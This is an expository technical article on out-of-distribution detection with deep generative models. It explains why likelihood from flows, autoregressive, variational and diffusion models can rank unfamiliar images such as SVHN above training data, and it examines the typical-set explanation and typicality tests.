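# Out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models, and why likelihood alone can mislead

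## Generative models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. It is needed because a trained network returns an output for any input of the right shape, and that output often looks as confident on strange inputs as on ordinary ones. Deep generative models seem well suited to the task because they learn the distribution of the inputs. They assign each new input a likelihood, which is its density or probability under the model, and a low likelihood appears to indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

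*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a small example of the problem, in which a network trained to classify handwritten digits is given pictures of clothing. The setup includes a standard precaution, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and uses disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. The network still classifies some of the clothes as digits with very little uncertainty, while some genuine digits are marked as uncertain.

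A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input partly because it divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it has, which usually don't include "none of these." Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with confidence, since training gave it no reason to learn what else distinguishes animals from aircraft. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) also cites a theoretical result that networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron, can reach arbitrarily high confidence on OOD inputs.

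### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Most machine learning assumes that every input will be in-distribution, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption.

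The assumption can fail through a semantic shift, in which inputs contain new kinds of content, like the airplane above, and none of the classifier's labels is correct. It can also fail through a covariate shift, in which the content stays the same but its appearance or the conditions change, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or scans come from another hospital. A correct label still exists in this case, but the model may miss it. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers moved from one dataset to another. One classifier reported collapsed lungs with high confidence in patients who had none. Heatmaps of the image regions behind its output concentrated on the upper right lung, as they did for its correct detections.

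Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift counts as OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The choice probably has to depend on what the detector is for. A hospital would want to be alerted to the X-rays just described, but its staff would soon switch off a detector that flagged every new scanner, including those the classifier handles well.

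Semantic shifts also differ in degree. Far OOD inputs look nothing like the training data, while near OOD inputs resemble it, such as images of dogs given to a network trained only on cats. Near OOD inputs are substantially harder to detect, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* argues that standard benchmarks contain too few of them. An outlier does not necessarily mean that the distribution has changed. For example, an oddly written 7 may lie in a low-density region of the digit distribution and still belong to it.

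Finally, a detector may judge one input at a time or a whole batch. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the batch version as a statistical test. They assume that the batch came from the model's distribution, and reject that assumption if the batch's average statistics are further from the model's than would often happen by chance. Batches make detection easier because an average over 100 independent inputs fluctuates only a tenth as much as the value for a single input. They can also reveal novel inputs that fall in a region full of normal data. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that one such input will look normal, but many will make the region more crowded than it should be. However, a batch test does not identify which inputs are unfamiliar, and a system that must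 act on each input as it arrives needs the harder, single-input version.

Experiments on this question mostly use public image collections. The researcher trains a model on one and takes the OOD inputs from another, with images of the same size. Five collections recur:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, in grayscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST: clothes, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST.
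- CIFAR-10: color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN: color crops of house numbers from street-level photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters shrink to the size they need.

### The classical proposal

Christopher Bishop set out the density approach in the 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. At the time, companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a network would stay reliable in routine service, and novel inputs were an important potential source of error. Bishop therefore proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tried it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

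The method is to fit a density $p(x)$ to the training inputs, choose a threshold $\lambda$, and accept an input only if $p(x) > \lambda$. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a version in which $\lambda$ might be chosen so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. The rationale is that the network learned little where training inputs were sparse, so its output there deserves little trust.

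Infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability, though, and something has to justify picking this one. What sets it apart is its volume: no other region with that much probability is smaller. The rule therefore rejects as much of the input space as it can for a given number of false alarms, which is the best policy if novel inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere. Scott and Blanchard derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If normal inputs have density $h_0$ and novel ones $h_1$, the best test at any fixed rate of false alarms flags an input when

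$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)} > t.$$

When $h_1$ is constant, the test reduces to flagging inputs with low density under $h_0$, but this equivalence isn't guaranteed for other choices of $h_1$.

Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 2, and that 90% of the training data are spread evenly below 1 and 10% evenly above it. A detector that flags the lowest-density inputs, and may raise false alarms on 10% of normal inputs, will flag everything above 1. If novel inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, it catches half of them. A detector that flagged only inputs below 1 could cover just a ninth of the range from 0 to 1 at the same false alarm rate, and would catch about 6%. But if the novel inputs all fall below 1, the density-based detector catches none.

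Scott and Blanchard call the cases in which the rule is optimal "extremely unlikely", and that seems right for images. An image drawn uniformly from the space of all possible pixel values looks like television static. The unfamiliar images people worry about are photographs of something else, which occupy a tiny, specific part of that space.

### How each kind of model yields a likelihood

Bishop's recipe needs a density for inputs with thousands of values, and for a long time nobody could fit one well. Four families of deep generative model now supply a likelihood or something close to it. (Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, do not offer one in any convenient form.)

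An autoregressive model puts the $D$ values of an input in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it. The likelihood is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN, the usual example for images, works through an image pixel by pixel and outputs a probability for every possible value of each pixel. The calculation uses the probability of each pixel's actual value and gives an exact likelihood for the image.

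A normalizing flow is also exact. It consists of an invertible network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a point $z=f(x)$ of the same dimension, with training arranged so that the points follow a simple noise distribution, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula converts the density of the noise into a density for the input:

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|.$$

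The first term measures how likely the noise point is. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. For example, if numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and $f$ halves them, the results have density 1 between 0 and 1. The derivative of $f$ is ½, and the formula gives ½, the correct density for the original numbers.

For a large network, the determinant would take too long to calculate, so flows such as Glow use layers that make it easy to compute. A coupling layer copies half of its input unchanged, then scales and shifts each value in the other half by amounts that neural networks compute from the copied half. The layer can be inverted because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half, and its determinant is the product of the scales.

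A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an input in two stages. It draws a hidden code $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, and a decoder network then defines $p(x\mid z)$. The likelihood of $x$ would require adding up over every possible code, which is not feasible. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ of plausible codes, and this gives a lower bound:

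$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the input, and the second penalizes a distribution of codes that differs from $p(z)$. The inequality complicates OOD detection because a low value may mean that the input is unlikely, or only that the encoder produced poor codes for it, since encoders aren't trained on unfamiliar inputs.

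Diffusion models learn to remove noise step by step, and generate an image by starting from pure noise. Treating the successive noisy versions as hidden codes gives a lower bound of the same kind as the VAE's. The alternative is to replace the random steps with a smooth path that carries each input $x_0$ at time 0 to a noise point $x_1$ at time 1, moving with velocity $v(x_t,t)$. The volume correction then accumulates along the path:

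$$\log p(x_0)=\log p_{\text{noise}}(x_1)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ measures how fast the paths spread apart, so the integral replaces the determinant used in a flow. In practice, a computer approximates the integral in a finite number of steps. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses 100 steps for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with a model trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It flags recordings with low likelihood.

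All four families learn by raising the likelihood of the training examples, or a bound on it. Maximizing the average log-likelihood is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, because the two objectives differ only by a term that does not depend on the model. OOD inputs do not appear in this objective, so their likelihood is limited only by the requirement that the total probability equal 1.

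### Bits per dimension

Likelihoods of images are absurdly small numbers, so papers usually report them as bits per dimension:

$$\text{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

A lower score means a more likely image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has $D=3{,}072$ values, each one of 256 levels, and a model that treated all images as equally probable would score exactly 8. The Glow model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) averaged 3.386 on the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on and 3.464 on new ones from the same collection. Over 3,072 values, this small difference adds up to about 240 bits, so the typical training image was roughly $2^{240}$ times as likely as the typical new one.

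Flows define a density over continuous values, but pixels take whole-number values, so a flow could assign unlimited density to those isolated points and make its likelihood meaningless. Experimenters prevent this by adding random noise to the pixel values during training. If the noise fills the gap between neighboring levels, the log-density averaged over the noise is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original image.

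### From a likelihood to a decision

A likelihood can flag an input as unfamiliar only if there is a threshold to compare it with. The same is true of other scores, such as the confidence score in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues tested their radiology model on Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, and its confidence score was 0.76, compared with about 0.80 on their ordinary examples. A handful of examples cannot show how often ordinary X-rays score that low, so we can't tell whether 0.76 marks the image as unfamiliar.

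The usual remedy is to score a set of in-distribution inputs that the model did not train on, decide what share of false alarms is tolerable, and read off the threshold. No OOD data are necessary for this. Measuring how well the detector works does require some. Take ten invented scores in bits per dimension, where higher means stranger:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.9 |
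| OOD | 2.9, 3.5, 3.7, 4.1, 4.4 |

If a false-alarm rate of 20% is acceptable, the detector can flag every input that scores above 3.3. It then flags one of the five in-distribution inputs (the one that scores 3.9) and catches four of the five OOD inputs. Raising the threshold to 4.0 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two OOD inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so we can compute it by counting pairs. The OOD score of 2.9 exceeds one in-distribution score, 3.5 and 3.7 exceed four each, and 4.1 and 4.4 exceed all five. That makes 19 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then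 tried to detect dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those of the known classes, and got an AUROC of 0.537.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC ignores how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, the detector that flags everything above 3.3 will raise about 250 false alarms for every OOD input it catches. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank in-distribution inputs as more anomalous than OOD inputs. Likelihood detectors rely on what *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) calls the "usual assumption" that in-distribution inputs have the higher likelihood, but on some standard pairs of image datasets, the OOD inputs do.

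## Experiments in which unfamiliar data score higher than training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues put the classical proposal to the test in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the 2018 paper from which most later work on likelihood reversals starts. They trained the normalizing flow Glow on one image collection, then measured its likelihoods on new images from that collection and on images from another. If low likelihood is a sign of unfamiliarity, the images from the other collection should have more bits per dimension. They had fewer:

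| Glow trained on | Tested on | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (new images) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (new images) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical SVHN image of a house number is therefore about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical new photograph from CIFAR-10, a ratio with almost 1,000 digits. The gap between training images and new ones is only about 240 bits. The gap between FashionMNIST and MNIST is about 880 bits over 784 values.

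Histograms show the whole SVHN collection shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images do not explain these averages. Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than it gave CelebA's faces. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet's own images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

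A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on house numbers, did about 1,000 bits per image worse on them, but this gap is small compared with the 3,300-bit difference between the two kinds of image.

### What the controls rule out

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, since a fault in one kind could have produced the result. RealNVP, an earlier flow, behaved like Glow, as did a PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of datasets. PixelCNN has no volume term, so the reversal does not depend on the change-of-variables formula. But all of these models learn from raw pixels by maximizing likelihood or a bound on it, and we can't tell from this comparison whether that shared training method causes the reversal.

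For Glow itself, the volume term looked like the culprit at first. The term for the noise point was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was so much higher that it reversed the total. The researchers then trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them. Its volume term is the same for every image, so it cannot favor any of them, yet SVHN still had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own training images. In this version the reversal must come from the noise term, the one that had looked healthy before. (The paper's own explanation, from an approximate analysis, is that SVHN's pixel values have nearly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less.)

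The gap is also unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, each started from different random parameters, left it almost unchanged. Averaging only cancels errors that differ between models, however, so it would not remove an error that all five shared. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

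The reversal disappears when the two datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, as expected under the classical proposal. So unfamiliarity alone does not give images high likelihoods, and the architecture can separate these two datasets.

Blank images received the highest likelihoods. A uniform gray square scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and a black one scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. An image can evidently score well without sharing any content with the training data. Random pixels scored 15.773 under the CIFAR-10 model, far worse than the 8 bits that result from giving every pixel value equal probability. Likelihood therefore works very well for detecting random noise, the kind of novelty for which the classical rule is optimal.

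### Other reports of the reversal

Two other groups reported the reversal in the same year. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used ordinary likelihood as a baseline for a detector that also uses disagreement among several models. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN, which means that the SVHN image had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in more than 92% of pairs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got an AUROC of 0.158 with PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN.

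Both groups also tried other OOD images, and those results help to show how far the problem extends:

| OOD images, for models trained on CIFAR-10 | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 0.075 |
| SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-10 images turned upside down | Glow | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.524 |
| Textures | PixelCNN++ | 0.694 |
| Scenes (Places365) | PixelCNN++ | 0.748 |
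| CelebA | Glow | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | Glow | 0.938 |
| Gaussian noise | Both | 1.000 |

Most of these results are not reversals. SVHN is an extreme case, and someone who tested only on shrunken ImageNet images might conclude that likelihood works. But in the middle of the table, Glow did no better than guessing on upside-down photographs, which a person would notice at once. Noise was sometimes hard too, and PixelCNN++ reached only 0.442 on noise that takes just two values.

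CIFAR-10 gets higher likelihoods than ImageNet whether the model was trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, which fits the asymmetry described above. The grayscale datasets show the same pattern in a weaker form. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on FashionMNIST and got an AUROC of 0.423 on MNIST. When they swapped the two datasets, the AUROC was 1.

Three years later, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) trained new PixelCNN models and reported similar gaps in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on SVHN, but 3.33 on CelebA, so faces did not produce a reversal. The FashionMNIST model averaged 2.78 on clothes, 1.50 on MNIST and 2.48 on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. They point out that the reversal helps data compression. Bits per dimension measure how much storage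 an image would need if the model were used for compression, and a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles would store house numbers in less space than the kind of photographs it was trained on.

Much of this evidence relies on SVHN, so a flaw in that dataset matters. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports that SVHN's test images appear to come from a simpler distribution than its training images, which makes their likelihoods misleadingly high. Nalisnick and colleagues used the test images, so the 1.075-bit gap may overstate the effect for house numbers in general. The flaw can't explain the reversal in general, because models trained on FashionMNIST also assign higher likelihoods to MNIST, and models trained on ImageNet assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

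### The models never generate these images

A model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't produce house numbers when asked for new images, although the enormous densities it gives them might lead us to expect it to. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found the reversal again in flows and diffusion models. They treat the models' failure to ever generate the OOD data they score so highly as the other half of the puzzle.

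A model can assign house numbers a higher density than its training data and still almost never generate them. Sampling follows probability, and density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density will rarely produce a sample if it is small enough. The absence of house numbers from the model's samples rules out the explanation that it learned them as ordinary members of its training distribution. It also means that an engineer who checks the model by looking at its samples will see nothing wrong.

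### Newer image models

Researchers still treat the reversal as an open problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) and Bhumika K and colleagues both take it as their starting point and propose detectors that don't rely on likelihood alone.

Better generative models may not solve the problem, even though Glow's images look crude by current standards. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of various sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst likelihoods on faces were poor detectors. AUROC improved with better likelihoods only up to a point, then fell as the likelihoods continued to improve.

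They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable model trained on ImageNet that generates 256 by 256 pixel images. It adds and removes noise in a compressed version of each image. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which measures the model's error in removing noise and approximates a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A high loss should indicate an unfamiliar image. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. On Describable Textures, which contains surfaces and patterns such as stripes, they write that the model "fails catastrophically."

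A further check suggests why the loss stayed low on texture images. When the researchers added noise to these images, the model often restored them accurately, even though it had never trained on that collection. What it had learned from denoising ImageNet photographs apparently carried over to textures.

This is weaker evidence than the Glow experiments in one respect, because the loss only approximates a bound and we can't conclude that the model's exact likelihoods are reversed. But most people who use a diffusion model as a detector will rely on a similar loss, so the failure matters to them either way. The result is also odd if the score is meant to measure unfamiliar content, since ImageNet is full of animals and yet the model detected the collection of plants and animals better than the other one.

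### Outside images

The evidence so far comes from images, and the reversal seems to be much less common elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues scored text with language models trained on a standard English corpus. The average AUROC over several kinds of OOD text was 0.775 for a model that predicts characters and 0.812 for one that predicts words. The reversal was clearly not general, although an average could hide a reversal on one kind of text.

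The most extensive test concerns tabular data, in which each input is a row of separate measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used all 47 tabular datasets in a public benchmark. For each, they trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows, then tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors in the study also fell below 0.5 on yeast, so the cause is probably the data rather than likelihood. The flow's average AUROC over all the datasets was 0.858, the highest of the 14 detectors.

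The study also proposes a formal definition, under which a failure counts as counterintuitive only if most other detectors do better than the flow and even the closest of them does so by a clear margin. None of the 47 datasets meets this definition. It is demanding, because a single detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule out a counterintuitive failure, and on yeast one detector was ahead by just 0.0002. The number of datasets on which the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5, one of 47, is more informative. However, the researchers chose each detector's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same datasets, which inflates every detector's scores and may have favored settings under which the flow avoids reversals. Still, no other detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any of the tabular datasets, so a failure like the one on SVHN is unlikely among them.

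Kim and colleagues credit the difference to two properties of tabular data. One is low dimension. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, whereas a small color image has 3,072. Suppose that OOD inputs score an average of one bit per value higher than in-distribution inputs. With 10 values the gap is 10 bits, which the ordinary variation between inputs can easily exceed. With 3,000 values the gap is 3,000 bits, but if the values vary independently, the ordinary variation grows only with the square root of their number, so OOD inputs almost always score higher.

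To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With CelebA as the training data, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. These results only partly support the explanation, because both pairs were still reversed at 30 components, which is an ordinary number of features for a table. The flow also reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the largest table in the benchmark, which has 1,555 features. High dimension therefore seems to worsen a reversal that has some other cause.

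The other property is weak correlation between features. Neighboring pixels usually have similar values, whereas the values in an age column only weakly predict those in a blood pressure column. To measure correlation roughly, the researchers estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four tabular examples. They also note that 23 of the 28 datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower had ratios below 50%. That figure would be easier to interpret with the corresponding share for the 19 datasets on which the flow ranked first or second.

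The finding does not extend to all tabular data, because the study leaves out raw genomic data. Such data can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features, and so resemble images in both feature count and correlation. The results on the study's 47 datasets therefore offer no reassurance about raw genomic data.

### When to expect a reversal

The clearest guide is the direction of the comparison. Kim and colleagues also trained Glow on image collections in both directions, with these AUROCs:

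| Collections A and B | Trained on A, OOD data from B | Trained on B, OOD data from A |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.072 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.085 | 0.990 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.154 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.526 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.509 |

A model is likely to score OOD images higher than its training data when the training images are varied and detailed and the OOD images are simpler, with large smooth areas and little change between neighboring pixels. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals in this sense, and digits are simpler than clothes. When the OOD images are more complex than the training images, likelihood usually detects them, often almost perfectly.

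When the two collections are about equally complex, the detector will probably be weak, and it's hard to predict whether it will score above or below 0.5. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, Choi and colleagues' Glow scored 0.756 and the Glow in this table scored 0.509. A RealNVP model trained on 1,024 components of the same images scored 0.399. The choice of model and the preparation of the images can evidently determine the result in such cases.

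Many faults make a deployed system's inputs simpler. For example, fog, a covered lens or a failed sensor removes detail from a camera's images. If a detector uses the likelihoods of a model like Glow, it may rate a plain gray frame from a failed camera as more normal than any input it has received before.

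## Probability density, probability mass and the typical set

A model can assign high density to images of house numbers yet almost never generate them, because density is different from probability mass. The difference is easy to calculate for a high-dimensional Gaussian.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Draw 3,072 independent numbers, as many as there are values in a small color image, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they form one point $x$, with log-density

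$$\log p(x)=-\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi)-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2},$$

where $\|x\|$ is the point's distance from the center. The density depends only on this distance and is highest at the center, where every number is 0.

The squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, and about 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8. The log-density at the usual distance is 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithms) lower than at the center, so the density at the center is about $10^{667}$ times as high. But the chance that a sample lands within even half the usual distance of the center is less than 1 in $10^{424}$.

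This happens because the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the center is proportional to $r^{3071}$. Between distances of 45 and 55, the density falls by a factor of $e^{500}$, but the volume of the shell grows by a factor of about $e^{616}$, so the outer shell holds far more probability. Beyond about 55.4, the density falls faster than the volume grows.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) imagined a high-dimensional Gaussian centered on a uniform gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. They suggested that deep generative models behave similarly, and that this explains why the models they had tested a year earlier assigned higher likelihood to some out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones.

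### The typical-set argument

The entropy $H(p)$ of a distribution is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. The typical set contains the outcomes that come close to this average. For a sequence of $N$ independent draws, the condition is

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-H(p)\right|\le\epsilon.$$

For any small $\epsilon$, the typical set holds more than $1-\epsilon$ of the probability once $N$ is large enough. For one draw from the Gaussian above, the condition for being in the set becomes $\tfrac12\left|3072-\|x\|^2\right|\le\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=78$, the points that satisfy it form a shell between 54.0 and 56.8 from the center. The center itself is outside the set, because the left side there equals 1,536.

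The argument for applying this to OOD detection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly all of a distribution's probability mass lies in its typical set.
2. Points outside the typical set can have a higher density than points inside it.
3. OOD inputs may lie at such points.
4. A detector should therefore flag inputs that are too likely as well as inputs that are too unlikely.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses this argument, attributing likelihood reversals to the thin shell.

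The Gaussian example proves premise 2. An experiment by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, supports premise 3. They treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, which let them calculate a bound on the true log-density of any image. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden code to zero, which moves the code toward the center of its Gaussian. These outliers tended to have higher densities than ordinary samples. High-density outliers can therefore exist, but the researchers built these to have high density, and images of house numbers may be nothing like them.

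Premise 1 is doubtful for single images. The theorem applies to long sequences of independent draws. A single Gaussian sample is such a sequence because its 3,072 numbers are drawn independently, but an image is not, because neighboring pixels depend on each other. Wang and colleagues know of similar results only for special classes of distribution, which don't cover most practical data. We can always define typical images as those with likelihoods near the average, but the range may have to be very wide to include most images.

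*The Signal in the Noise* compared the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images and found that CIFAR-10 had both the highest and the lowest. A detector that flagged both extremes gave its highest scores to CIFAR-10 images, including simple ones with plain backgrounds.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the argument into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training data, as an estimate of the entropy.
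2. Take in-distribution data that the model did not train on, and draw 50 random batches of $M$ inputs from it, with replacement. For each batch, calculate how far its average negative log-likelihood lies from the training average, in either direction.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances. (Resampling data in this way is known as bootstrapping.)
4. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

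With Glow, the test flagged these shares of OOD batches:

| Trained on | OOD data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (typed letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

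The typicality test flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches. Ten house-number images are therefore enough to detect the best-known case in which a model assigns higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to in-distribution data. However, an ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well in nearly every row of the results, so the benefit seems to come from checking for unusually high as well as unusually low likelihoods, rather than from anything specific to typical sets.

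The test fails when OOD inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST images almost the same likelihoods as images of clothes, and the test caught only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size. With a VAE instead of the PixelCNN, it caught 99% of batches of two. For Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could have separated the two sets.

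Step 1 also departs from the theory. A model's typical set depends on the model's entropy, and the natural way to estimate that entropy is to average over images the model generates. When the researchers tried this with Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test detected none of the NotMNIST batches of 25, while the version based on training data detected all of them. They attribute the failure mainly to the wider spread of likelihoods among generated images. The version that works therefore checks whether new inputs have likelihoods like those of the training data. This is a sensible check, but its success is only weak evidence for the theory about the model's typical set.

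### One input at a time

For $M=1$, the test scores each input by the distance between its own negative log-likelihood and the training average. *The Signal in the Noise* reports these AUROCs for flow-matching models:

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
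| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

Typicality helps greatly where the likelihoods are reversed and does slightly worse than likelihood everywhere else. It scores below 0.5 when a CIFAR-10 model is tested on CelebA, because the likelihoods of faces cluster near the CIFAR-10 average while those of CIFAR-10 images are widely spread. *LACToS* (2026), which uses typicality to find strange regions within an image, describes it as more effective than likelihood for judging whole images, but that is true of only two of the five pairs in this table.

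The same study distorted CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways. Low-contrast images tended to have higher likelihoods than the originals (AUROC 0.19), and scoring by typicality instead raised the AUROC to 0.69. For simulated fog, typicality raised it from 0.33 to 0.48, which is still about chance. Averaged over all 19 distortions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69.

### Tests that use more than the likelihood

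An input can have a typical likelihood and still look nothing like a sample. Wang and colleagues describe a sequence that repeats a single pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. The average square is exactly 1, so the sequence lies in the middle of the Gaussian shell and passes the typicality test, although random noise would never repeat like this. *StressDream* (2026), a paper about steering video models, notes that a typical Gaussian sample has many statistics close to their expected values, and the likelihood is only one of them.

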